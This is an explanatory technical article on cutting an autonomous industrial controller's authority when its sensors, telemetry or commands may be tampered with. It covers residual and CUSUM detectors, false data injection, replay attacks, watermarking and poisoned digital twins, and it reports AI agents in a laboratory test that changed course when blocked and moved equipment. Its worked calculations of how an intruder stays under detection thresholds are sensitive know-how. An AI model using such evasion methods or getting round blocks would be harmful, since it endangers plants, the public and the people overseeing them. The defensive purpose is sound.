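# Reducing an autonomous control system's authority when its sensors, telemetry or commands can no longer be trusted

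## Why suspected tampering is an operating condition

Computers control many industrial processes, vehicles and public utilities. They read sensors, decide what to do, and operate pumps, valves or motors without waiting for a person. If an intruder alters the measurements or inserts commands, a controller that is working correctly can still destroy the equipment. Operators can treat suspected tampering as a security incident, which analysts investigate before anyone changes how the plant runs. Or they can treat it as an operating condition, like a failed sensor or a power cut, for which engineers have prepared a response that starts at once.

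Treating suspected tampering as an operating condition leads to a design rule: when tampering is suspected, the control system immediately loses permissions, stops accepting data or commands over the suspect paths, and hands control to a simpler system or to people. It regains its autonomy only after checks. The parts of this rule come from control theory, industrial security, aviation and nuclear operations rather than from a single founding text. People in these fields developed them for different reasons, often without tampering in mind.

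### The control loop and what autonomy adds

Computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment are usually called operational technology (OT). The basic unit of these systems is the control loop, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property, such as water level, and sends the number to a controller. The controller compares it with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the command and so changes the physical process, which control engineers call the plant. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Telemetry means the measurements and status reports sent by cable, telephone line, radio or satellite from the plant to whatever controls or supervises it.

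Feedback loops tolerate a good deal of error. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a literature survey, treats noise and estimation error as inherent in real systems and feedback as a standard remedy, in which the controller repeatedly compares its estimate of the current output with the desired output and corrects the difference. But if the estimate is false, the controller brings the estimated output to its target while the real output may end up elsewhere.

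More can go wrong in an autonomous control system than in a traditional one. According to *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023), designers of a traditional system typically know the model of the plant, the environment stays within stated physical limits, and people issue commands from a finite, well-defined set. An autonomous system also takes over the planning that people do in a traditional one. Its goals form an open set, its designers cannot easily bound its environment in advance, and its plans reach much further ahead, where predictions are less certain. Because it selects its own actions from a wide range, a damaging action can look like an ordinary one.

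A water tank shows how this works. The tank has a floor area of 10 square metres. The water stands at 3 metres and overflows at 5. A pump can deliver up to 0.05 cubic metres a second, customers draw 0.02, and the controller receives one level reading a minute. At full pumping the level rises by

60 × (0.05 − 0.02) / 10 = 0.18 metres a minute,

so the remaining 2 metres last about 11 minutes. A conventional controller might simply switch the pump on at one level and off at another. An autonomous one might fill the tank at night because electricity is cheap, or ahead of a forecast peak in demand. For such a controller, several minutes of full pumping are routine, and a supervisor watching only the pump would see nothing odd until late.

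Water systems are a realistic example. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reported that recent cyberattacks had hit hundreds of them in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, and some of it had default passwords or no passwords at all.

### Why the controller cannot wait for a verdict

Suppose a controller pumps water into a tank at full rate whenever the level reads below 3 metres, and the reading freezes at 2.9. Sediment may have jammed the float, or an intruder may be sending "2.9" every minute. The controller computes the same command in either case because its calculation doesn't include the cause of the error, and the tank overflows after the same 11 minutes.

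Control theorists model tampering in the same equations as faults. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the controller receives y + a_y, the true measurement plus whatever an attacker has added, and the plant receives u + a_u, the computed command plus whatever an attacker has added. Faults enter as one more added term. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) had already used this additive form for a water network, covering leaks, shifts in demand, and pump and sensor failures as well as attacks on the measurements.

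To find out which of these has happened, somebody has to read logs, inspect devices and perhaps drive to the site. If that took only an hour and the pump kept running, the tank would overflow for 49 minutes and spill about 88 cubic metres of water.

The case is harder when the reading may be true. The pump is delivering 0.02 cubic metres a second, which matches demand, yet the level reading starts to drop by 0.06 metres a minute. This could be caused by a leak of 0.01 cubic metres a second, or by an intruder who subtracts a further 0.06 metres from each reading. If there is a leak, the controller should pump more, but if the readings are forged, pumping more floods the site. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) treats the general problem, in which a disturbance could account for the same measurements as an attack, so the operator cannot conclude whether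 an attack is present.

Even without knowing whether the readings are forged or the leak is real, the operator can choose a response that is tolerable in both cases. The better choice here is to stop the controller from pumping faster than 0.02 cubic metres a second. With that cap, the real level stays at 3 metres if the readings are forged. If the leak is real, the tank takes 50 minutes to run dry, which leaves time to send someone to look. Without the cap, the tank could overflow in 11 minutes. If customers stopped drawing water altogether, the tank would still overflow in about 17 minutes with the cap, compared with less than 7 at full pumping.

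If a control system could quickly tell an attack from a fault, it might not need to treat suspected tampering as an operating condition. Researchers have tried to make this distinction. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) notes that when a motorised inlet valve in an industrial control system fails, the flow sensor behind it shows the change, but when the flow sensor fails, the valve keeps working as before. An attacker who wants a forged flow reading to look plausible therefore has to tamper with the valve as well, whereas a fault can affect the sensor alone. The paper also suggests that faults are abrupt, while attackers imitate the normal process. These are hypotheses about how attackers will behave, and an attacker who reads them can imitate a fault instead. Li and colleagues are more hopeful because their mathematical analysis finds that attacks and ordinary uncertainties, including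 faults, act on different subspaces of the system's input and output data. They use this result to build schemes that detect both at once, but their analysis assumes a linear plant with known matrices, which many real plants match only near their usual operating point.

Such methods are useful because the repair depends heavily on the cause. A jammed float needs cleaning, while an intrusion means checking everything the intruder could have reached. But the first cut in permissions does not have to wait until the cause is known.

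How quickly the system's authority must be cut depends on the plant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, scales the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the consequences. Minor uncertainty may warrant a second look or a lower speed, while loss of trusted state or safety-critical sensing may require immediate fallback. This is close to the rule discussed here, but it applies to any loss of trust, not only suspected tampering.

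### How an attacker differs from a fault

Existing protection against faults mostly relies on an assumption that attackers violate, so it may not be enough against tampering, even if the harm is the same.

Pinto explains that engineers give each component, such as a pump or a sensor, a probability of failing before a given time, and that an analyst can use these probabilities to compute the chance of a serious accident. The standard defence is redundancy, in which two or three sensors measure the same quantity and a voting scheme decides which reading to trust. Redundancy makes simultaneous failure very unlikely as long as the sensors fail independently. If each of two level sensors has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days.

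An intruder who reaches the network that carries two sensors' readings can alter both. The chance of losing both is then roughly the chance of a break-in, so the second sensor adds almost no protection. When a system takes a majority vote of three sensors, forging two readings is enough to make it discard the correct one. NIST likewise warns that the extensive redundancy in systems that supervise pipelines and water networks may not be enough against a malicious attack. Even without an intruder, identical parts can fail together because they share a defect. Designers address this with diversity, as in the Boeing 777, whose primary control system uses different processors, programming languages and compilers. Diversity also makes an intruder's work harder, but an intruder can still attack each version in turn.

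A worn float sticks at a position unrelated to the alarm limits engineers have set, but an attacker can choose which signal to falsify and how. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of that choice on a standard model of a chemical reactor, which normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. The simulated attacker could control one sensor at a time. Forging the reading for one of the reactants at the top of its range for 30 hours never brought the pressure to the limit, and the plant withstood false readings of the production rate about as well. But when the attacker forged a pressure reading at the bottom of its range, the controller closed down the purge valve to raise a pressure that was already adequate, and the real pressure passed 3,000 after about 20 hours. Blocking signals had much less effect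 than falsifying them. In 20 runs, each with a 20-hour blockage, the pressure never exceeded 2,900.

A random fault would have hit the pressure sensor only by chance, but an attacker who knows the plant would target it deliberately. The experiment simulated one slow, well-designed process, and Cárdenas and colleagues warn that large control systems are often less resilient. Because the process was slow, the defenders also had hours to notice the attack, whereas with the tank they have minutes.

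Attackers can also adapt by learning what the detector looks for and shaping false data to pass it, so engineers cannot model their behaviour with a fixed probability distribution as they can a bearing's failures. This adaptation can be quick. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, AI models changed course when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

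Suspected tampering calls for a different response from an ordinary fault, both in which signals to trust and in when to restore autonomy. When one sensor fails, engineers normally still trust its neighbours and may even use them to reconstruct the missing value. But if an intruder may control the sensor, every signal that shares its network or passwords also becomes less trustworthy. If a faulty sensor gives sensible readings again after a technician tightens a loose wire, the problem is over. After an intrusion, sensible readings are much weaker evidence of recovery because the intruder can supply them. The rule therefore requires positive checks before autonomy returns, whereas a quiet period might be enough after a fault. Attackers can also learn the rule and may try to trigger the cut in authority deliberately.

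### What the agencies ask for

Reducing automation in stages is an old idea. NIST's guide recommends that operational technology (OT) systems degrade gracefully, from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with operators more involved, to manual operation with no automation.

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which applies similar thinking to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, which covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. The agencies ask operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, and to give any process that uses AI a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control.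 They also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators' safety and incident plans should include how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible but false output. The agencies generally place predictive machine-learning models at the levels close to the equipment and language models in the business networks above.

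Following the document is voluntary, and operators choose their own thresholds. Greig reported in October 2026 that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants binding rules on OT security, but the coalition's proposal concerns equipment owned by US federal agencies.

The guidance also stops short of the rule that doubt about the inputs is enough by itself to reduce what the AI may do. Its example of a reason to revert is AI output that falls below performance or safety thresholds. But if a forged reading makes a tank appear low, the controller will pump, and its output may look faultless. A threshold on output quality would not catch the error until the water was already high, and then only if the operator had another way to see the level. The agencies recommend alternative sensors, and training staff to check AI output against separate instruments or their own senses, partly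 because people who rely on automation lose the skill to run a plant by hand. CISA and its partners leave it to operators to combine these measures into such a rule.

### The order of the response

The response begins with detection, usually by residual tests, which compare each reading with what a model of the plant predicts. The system also checks commands and closes the paths by which bad ones arrive. Doubt then lowers the system's authority, and control passes to people or to a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance, as in the Simplex architecture, while the plant moves to a safe state using whatever signals remain. The system regains its autonomy last, and slowly. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for software that manages retail operations, likewise restricts the system's authority as soon as trust falls, to nothing if necessary, and restores it one level at a time on sustained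 valid evidence.

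## Detecting that measurements no longer match the plant

A control system can detect a false reading by comparing it with a prediction based on the plant's physics, which an intruder can't change even if they alter the readings. For example, a program can calculate what the water level in a tank should be from the previous level, the inflow and the outflow. The difference between the sensor's reading and this prediction is the residual. Residuals that are too large or too persistent to be noise count as model-plant divergence.

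### From prediction to alarm

On the tank, the detector repeats a short calculation every minute. It starts by predicting the next level from the latest reading and the flows:

ŷ(k+1) = y(k) + 60 × (Q_in − Q_out) / 10

Here y(k) is the reading in minute k, the flows are in cubic metres a second, and 10 is the floor area. When the next reading arrives, the detector subtracts the prediction to get the residual, r = y − ŷ. It then divides r by σ, the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation, which is 0.02 metres in this example. Finally it squares the result and compares it with a threshold:

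g = (r / σ)², with an alarm if g exceeds the threshold.

When the level sensor freezes at 2.90 metres while the pump runs at full rate, the model predicts 3.08 metres but the sensor still reports the old level, giving a residual of −0.18 metres. That is nine times the usual noise, so g is 81 and the alarm sounds after one minute, about ten minutes before the tank overflows.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, g follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the probability that g will exceed any given threshold by chance. For a threshold of 6.63 the probability is 1 in 100, and for 10.83 it is 1 in 1,000. The tank produces 1,440 readings a day, so the lower threshold gives about 14 false alarms a day and the higher one about 1.4. The false alarm rate matters a great deal if every alarm reduces the system's autonomy.

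The higher threshold also lets larger errors through. In the case where a leak and a forgery looked the same, the level reading fell by 0.06 metres a minute without explanation. That is three times the noise, so g is about 9, above the lower threshold but below the higher one.

For a plant with many sensors, the same test becomes g = rᵀ S⁻¹ r, where r is the vector of residuals and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how noisy each residual is and how closely the residuals move together. Two residuals that normally rise and fall together can therefore trigger an alarm by moving apart, even if neither is unusual by itself.

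### Adding up small deviations

The chi-square test above looks at one reading at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones. An error slightly below the threshold can therefore continue all day. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r| / σ − δ), with an alarm if S exceeds τ.

The total starts at zero and returns to zero after each alarm. The allowance δ has to be larger than the average of |r| / σ in normal operation, or the total would climb even without a fault. For normally distributed noise that average is 0.80, so an allowance of 1.2 is enough. With τ set to 5, the unexplained fall of 0.06 metres a minute adds about 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 to the total with each reading, and the alarm sounds on about the third. By a standard approximation, noise alone would trigger this test only once every week or two.

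*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared the two kinds of test on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. One of its controllers keeps the water near neutral by switching an acid pump on above pH 7.05 and off below 6.95. When the researchers forged a high pH reading, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore the "off" command and report that it was off, only the cumulative test raised an alarm. Most of the earlier research they surveyed had used tests without memory.

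The researchers had made no effort to hide in these trials. An intruder who knows about the detector can do much better.

### False data that agree with the model

In 2009, three computer scientists showed that some false data leave the residual exactly as it was, however large the error. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied how a grid's control centre works out the state of the network from its meters. The state x is a list of quantities such as voltage angles, and the meter readings y depend on it through

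y = Hx + e,

where e is measurement error and H is a matrix that engineers derive from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines. There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre computes the best fit, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWy, with W giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then checks the residual y − Hx̂ and suspects bad data if the residual is too large.

Suppose the attacker picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. Putting y + Hc into the formula for the best fit gives x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc is simply c. The new residual is

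(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

This is the old residual, so the forged readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed. Lowering the threshold doesn't help.

The same thing can happen on the tank if it has two level sensors. If they read 3.01 and 2.99 metres, the best estimate is 3.00, and each sensor differs from it by 0.01. An intruder who subtracts half a metre from both readings moves the estimate to 2.50, but each sensor still differs from it by 0.01.

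Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know H, which is hard to obtain, and alter every meter on which Hc is not zero. But there may be few such meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount after compromising only 10 meters. The result uses a linear approximation of power flow, so on a real grid the residual might change somewhat.

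Securing a set of meters that is enough to determine the state by itself prevents the attack, which no setting of the detector can do. The attacker cannot alter the secured meters, so Hc must be zero on all of them, and that is possible only when c is zero.

### Replayed readings and secret signals

An intruder can also deceive the detector without knowing the model. In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) analysed an attacker who records the sensors while the plant is in a steady state, then plays the recording back while sending harmful commands to the equipment.

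The intruder might record an hour of the tank's level readings on a quiet night, when the level stays near 3 metres and the pump matches demand. The next night the intruder feeds those readings to the controller and runs the pump at full rate. The controller's model assumes a pumping rate of 0.02 cubic metres a second, so it predicts a steady level, which matches the recording. The residuals look normal because they come from genuine readings, and the tank overflows in 11 minutes.

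An attacker therefore needs different knowledge and access for different attacks. In *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* (2012), Teixeira, Pérez and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, what data they can read and what data they can alter. They demonstrated replay and other attacks on a wirelessly controlled process with four water tanks. Keeping the plant's model secret gives some protection against the kind of false data that Liu and colleagues describe, but little against replay.

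To distinguish current measurements from recorded ones, Mo and Sinopoli proposed that the controller add a small, secret random signal, Δu, to each command. The plant responds to this signal, and the detector, which also receives the signal, includes the expected response in its predictions. A recording contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one. Control engineers call this technique physical watermarking, after the hidden marks that identify the owner of an image or a film.

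The watermark has a cost, because it disturbs the plant that the controller is trying to hold steady. On the tank, changing the pump's flow by Δu for a minute moves the level by 6Δu metres. If the intruder made the recording while watermarking was already on, the residual during a replay contains both the old response and the missing new one, and its variance rises from σ² to

σ² + 2 × (6s)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the watermark. Let s be 0.002 cubic metres a second, a tenth of the normal flow. The probability that a reading exceeds the 6.63 threshold rises from 1% to only about 5%, so the chance of an alarm within the 11 minutes is about 43%. With s at 0.005, a quarter of the normal flow, the probability is about 27% for each reading and 97% over the 11 minutes. But then the pump constantly speeds up and slows down, and the level shifts at random by about 3 centimetres a minute,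 even on the many days when nobody is attacking.

Researchers have tried to improve the trade-off between control performance and detection. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, choose the signal by optimising this trade-off, and give a procedure for plants whose parameters are unknown. In *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024) replace the independent noise with a feedback term based on the estimated state after a random delay, and apply it to a temperature control example. A detector can also make better use of a weak watermark by looking for the secret signal itself in the residual instead of only checking the residual's size.

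This kind of watermark does not protect against an intruder who alters live readings instead of replacing them with a recording. If the intruder subtracts a slowly growing offset from the true level, the readings still contain the plant's response to the watermark. An intruder who can read the commands can also defeat the watermark by calculating the expected response and adding it to the recording.

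### How far a hidden attacker can push the plant

Urbina and colleagues proposed judging a detector by how far an attacker can push the plant in a given time without being detected, plotted against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors have the same rate of false alarms, the better one is the one that keeps the attacker from pushing the plant as far. The share of attacks caught is a poor measure of a detector's value, because a well-informed attacker can always stay just below the threshold, which makes the share zero.

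Consider an intruder who wants the tank to overflow and makes the reported level lag a little further behind the real one every minute. The controller sees 3 metres and pumps slightly more than customers draw. Without an attack, |r| / σ averages 0.80. A constant bias of 1.05σ raises this average to 1.2, which is exactly the CUSUM allowance, so the running total no longer tends to fall but does not tend to rise either. The bias is 1.05 × 0.02 = 0.021 metres a minute, and at that speed the 2-metre margin lasts

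2 / 0.021 ≈ 95 minutes.

This calculation assumes independent, normally distributed residual noise, correct flow readings, and an intruder who knows σ and the allowance. It also counts the attack as hidden as long as the total has no upward trend. But sensor noise still makes the total fluctuate, and it would cross a threshold of 5 after about 50 minutes on average, so the intruder would probably be caught before the tank overflowed.

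An intruder who fully controls the reading can avoid this risk by removing the noise and holding the residual at exactly 1.2σ. The drift is then 0.024 metres a minute, no alarm sounds, and the margin lasts 83 minutes. The intruder can shorten this by a few minutes by starting with one larger jump that stays just below the alarm threshold. The table compares this attacker's options under the tests described so far.

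| Test on the tank | False alarms | Largest hidden drift | Time to use up 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, threshold 6.63 | 14 a day | 0.051 m a minute | 39 minutes |
| Chi-square, threshold 10.83 | 1.4 a day | 0.066 m a minute | 30 minutes |
| CUSUM, allowance 1.2, threshold 5 | one every week or two | 0.024 m a minute, after an initial jump | about 80 minutes |

The cumulative test is better on both counts. But all three tests restart the model each minute from the latest reported level, so the error the intruder has already built up never appears in the residual. A second, slower test could start from an old reading and add up all the flows since then. After 95 minutes of drift at 0.021 metres a minute, about 20 cubic metres more water would have entered the tank than left it, while the reported level had not moved. A 1% error in the flow meters could account for only two or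 three of those cubic metres. To hide within an error of 1% of normal demand, the intruder would have to slow down to about 0.0012 metres a minute and would need 28 hours to build up the same error. The slower test fails if the intruder can forge the flow readings too.

Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage for cumulative tests on a real tank. The controller stopped the inflow at 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so an attacker had to hide an error of 0.3 metres. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. The test without memory let the attacker spill a large amount of water unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The cumulative test prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight false alarms a day, and the estimate is based on about three alarms in eight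 hours of normal operation.

A more accurate model also slowed hidden attacks. In the acid-dosing stage, a pH below 5 would damage membranes and pipes. An attacker avoiding detection needed less than 3 minutes to reach that level when the detector used a linear model, and more than 5 minutes when it used the best nonlinear one. Attacks on sensors were easier to hide than attacks on pumps and valves, because an intruder can choose the exact value of a forged reading but cannot predict exactly how the plant will respond to a command.

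### Trials on a sodium loop and a research reactor

Many industrial plants are too complicated to check with a one-line mass balance, so engineers have tried to learn normal behaviour from data. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The test used the laboratory's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which circulates molten sodium as some advanced reactors do but has no nuclear core.

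The team chose 214 of the loop's 11,899 signals and trained detectors on 30 days of normal data. They then imitated attacks by altering copies of recorded data, so they did not have to disturb the real loop and knew exactly what the true readings were. The attacks included biased thermocouples, delayed signals, replays and false valve positions, each at five levels of severity. The team computed each detector's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from an attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

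| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden shifts in a signal's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | Errors in predicting a signal from the last 25 minutes | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | Broken relationships between signals | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data) | Readings that it cannot reconstruct well | 0.580 |

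These are weak results for a system whose alarms would change how a reactor runs. The loop's processed data arrive every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a detector that misjudged only 1% of normal readings would raise about 29 false alarms a day. Blakely and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound because they did little tuning.

More severe attacks were often no easier to detect, and two kinds tended to become harder to detect as their severity increased. One attack rounded the readings, so that 23.47291 degrees became 23.5, and added some noise. Change point detection, the best detector, did worse than guessing against this attack because it relies on tiny variations in the signal. Rounding removed them, so the false data looked steadier than the true data. The LSTM did best against this attack, with an AUC of 0.689. An operator could run several detectors together, but their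 false alarms would add up.

The ranking of the four detectors is probably more reliable than the score for any one attack, because the published figures are inconsistent. The full report lists 243 runs over 12 attack scenarios. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025), a shorter paper from the same team, lists 300 runs over 15 scenarios but gives the same averages. It also describes coordinated attacks on several sites as the easiest to detect, at 0.739, yet reports 0.903 for attacks that broke the laws of thermodynamics.

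Purdue University has connected a model to a working reactor. Its small research reactor, PUR-1, was the first in the United States to be licensed for fully digital instrumentation and control. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a digital twin, which runs alongside the plant and uses its data to stay up to date. The twin combines physical equations with machine-learned models and keeps pace with the reactor's one-second cycle.

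The twin uses a Kalman filter to detect anomalies. Like the tank model, the filter predicts the next measurement, but it then moves its estimate only part of the way towards the sensor's reading. This leaves less room for hidden drift. On the tank, a steady drift would build up twice the residual if the filter moved halfway each time, so an intruder could hide only half as much drift for a given residual. The PUR-1 filter scales its residuals and applies a chi-square test. Theos and colleagues give the example of a 5% false-alarm probability, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.84. With one test a second, that would mean 4,320 false alarms a day. They therefore add a margin to the threshold and count alarms over time, so that a brief change of setpoint does not look like a lasting deviation.

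They also ran the complete twin while the reactor went from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero, twice. Even without an attack, its predictions of reactor power differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. The team mainly blames inaccurate curves for the effect of the control rods and errors passed from one model to the next. A detector that relied on these predictions would have to tolerate differences of about that size, so it could miss tampering that stayed within that margin. The twin can still give operators an approximate picture of quantities that no sensor measures.

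### Why divergence does not reveal its cause

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction, and either can be wrong. The tank's unexplained fall of 0.06 metres a minute could come from a forgery, a leak or an outdated model. The residual would be the same if the utility had connected a new street that draws 0.01 cubic metres a second and nobody had added it to the model.

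Measurements at PUR-1 can deviate for harmless reasons. An ultrasonic sensor that measures the position of a test rod picked up reflections from nearby objects and produced false jumps, so the team moved the sensor. Lost data packets can also cause deviations, and the twin's anomaly test puts persistent deviations from network faults in the same category as those from attacks. Theos and colleagues warn that models trained on past data become unreliable when the plant enters conditions the data did not cover.

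Blakely and colleagues propose distinguishing faults from attacks by checking the physics and the control logic separately. They added 5 degrees to one thermocouple's readings, which raised them above the 250-degree setpoint at which a heater should switch off. The heater did not respond as it should have, and they took this mismatch as a sign of attack. They argue that when a sensor is faulty, the controller acts on the wrong reading, so the heater's behaviour remains consistent with that reading.

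This reasoning depends on where the forgery happens. The team altered the data after it was recorded, so the heater had responded to the true temperature. But if an intruder forges a reading before it reaches the controller, the heater switches off just as it would with a faulty sensor, and the mismatch disappears. The check is still useful against an intruder who deceives only the operators' screens or takes over the heater. Data from outside the physical process may help more. The PUR-1 team gave a machine-learning model data from the computer network as well as the reactor, and used it to distinguish normal, abnormal and cybersecurity-related events.

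### When the model itself is corrupted

Everything so far assumes that the intruder can alter the data but not the model. A learned twin gives an attacker more targets. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense (Final)*, by Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes 18 attacks on an experimental control system in which learned twins predicted reactor malfunctions and determined control actions. Some attacks corrupted the twins' training data, some the live data, and some the models themselves. The researchers built the system once with conventional machine learning and once with software that automates model design, and found neither version inherently more secure. They rated likelihood and impact only qualitatively, so their results do not show how quickly such an attack would do damage. Yockey (2023), in *Cyber-resilience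 of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, studied the same three targets on a simulated pressurised-water reactor and on a testbed with data from real controllers.

The tank illustrates what corrupted training data can do. Suppose its twin corrects itself every half hour to return the average residual to zero, which is a reasonable way to deal with a badly calibrated flow meter. An intruder starts with the hidden drift of 0.021 metres a minute. After half an hour the twin has adjusted to that drift, so the residuals look normal again and the intruder can double it to 0.042. Half an hour later the intruder can raise it to 0.063. Because the twin adjusts to false data, the 2-metre margin is gone after about 62 minutes instead of 95.

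Engineers have to update the twin, or it will stop matching the plant and raise false alarms, but automatic updates can let an intruder train it to accept an attack. They can reduce the risk by stopping all updates as soon as residuals become suspicious, retraining only on data they have checked by other means, and comparing each new version with an older copy stored out of the intruder's reach. Limiting what the twin can do also helps. At PUR-1, data flow from the reactor to the twin through a one-way link, and the twin can send commands only to a separate test rod in the reactor pool. A corrupted twin could still mislead the operators, but it could not move the reactor's own control rods.

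## Unauthorised commands and closing the paths they arrive by

An intruder who can send commands to a plant can cause damage without forging any measurements. A single message that sets the tank's pump to full rate leaves 11 minutes before the tank overflows. Residual tests can raise an alarm only after the water has begun to rise, but a check on the command can block it before the pump changes speed. A failed check also suggests that the path the command came by may be compromised, and the operator may have to close that path.

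### Checking the sender and the message

A common way to check the sender is a message authentication code. The controller and the pump share a secret key, K. With each command m the controller sends a counter n, which goes up by one every time, and a tag

t = MAC(K, n, m),

where MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The pump computes the tag again from the command and counter it received, and obeys only if the two tags match. If an intruder changes 0.02 to 0.05 on the way, they no longer match. A random guess at a 64-bit tag is right about once in 18 billion billion attempts. An intruder could also record a genuine command and send it again later with its tag, so the pump refuses any command whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted.

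A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The controller signs with a private key and the pump checks with a public one, so a thief who opens the pump finds nothing that would help forge commands. Neither method hides the command's contents. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) generally puts signing ahead of encryption, because encryption can delay messages that have to arrive on time. Unencrypted messages also stay readable when a certificate expires, so the plant need not halt. The "zero trust" in the title is the principle that no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network.

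The next check is whether the sender has permission to give the command. The billing department's computer may read the tank's level but has no reason to set the pump, and a contractor may need to change settings only on the day of a repair. CISA suggests limiting privileged access to when someone needs it, and requiring a second proof of identity for changes to a critical controller's program or firmware. In existing plants, the second proof is often physical presence at the machine.

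Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Secure versions of the industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, as the agency noted in a separate guide quoted by MeriTalk, but Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure, cited in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), thinks many sites cannot retrofit cryptography safely. A cheaper option is to keep the old devices and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between network segments. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that this protects only what the gateway covers, so an intruder on the pump's side of it can still send the pump any command.

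Attackers exploited missing checks of this kind on 29 December 2025, when they hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto remote terminal units at most of the farms. A grid company monitors and controls a farm through these units, and the firmware made them restart endlessly. Some of the units could have checked a digital signature on new firmware, but nobody had switched that feature on, and it had a flaw that would have let an intruder bypass it. Some operator workstations escaped damage because their administrator password was not the default and the attackers failed to break in.

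### When the credentials are genuine

A device can't distinguish its owner from an intruder who has the right password. Keys have the same limitation, because a correct tag proves that the sender holds key K, and an intruder who has taken over the controller holds K too. The intruder's commands therefore pass the checks on sender, content, replay and permission. The only remaining check is whether the command makes sense given what the plant is doing.

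On the tank, the pump could calculate how fast it may safely run. Each 0.01 cubic metres a second of pumping raises the level by 0.06 metres a minute if customers draw nothing. Suppose operators need 5 minutes to notice a bad command and cancel it, and want the level to stay at or below 4.5 metres in that time whatever the demand. The pump should then refuse any rate above

q_max = (4.5 − h) / (6 × 5),

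where h is the present level in metres. At 3 metres the limit is 0.05, the pump's full rate. At 4 metres it is about 0.017, and at 4.5 metres it is zero. If the pump applies the limit again at every reading, the tank will not overflow, no matter who sends the commands. But an intruder who also forges the level as 3 metres gets full pumping back. The check therefore needs its own sensor, such as a float switch wired directly to the pump.

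CISA's guide describes a similar method, specification-based detection, in which engineers define the range of valid behaviour in advance, much as they would for a simple safety system. It also suggests fixed rules for rare commands, such as those that disable a component, and alarms for a device that sends messages too often. These alarms can expose an impostor even on a network without authentication.

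Some unauthorised commands are hard to tell from legitimate ones. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a plant that generates electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to the plant's staff, the attackers switched its controllers to stop mode and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The company first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way and stopping a controller is normal during maintenance. A rule that allowed stop commands during maintenance would have let these through. If the controllers had also required someone to turn a key at the cabinet, remote attackers could not have stopped them this way.

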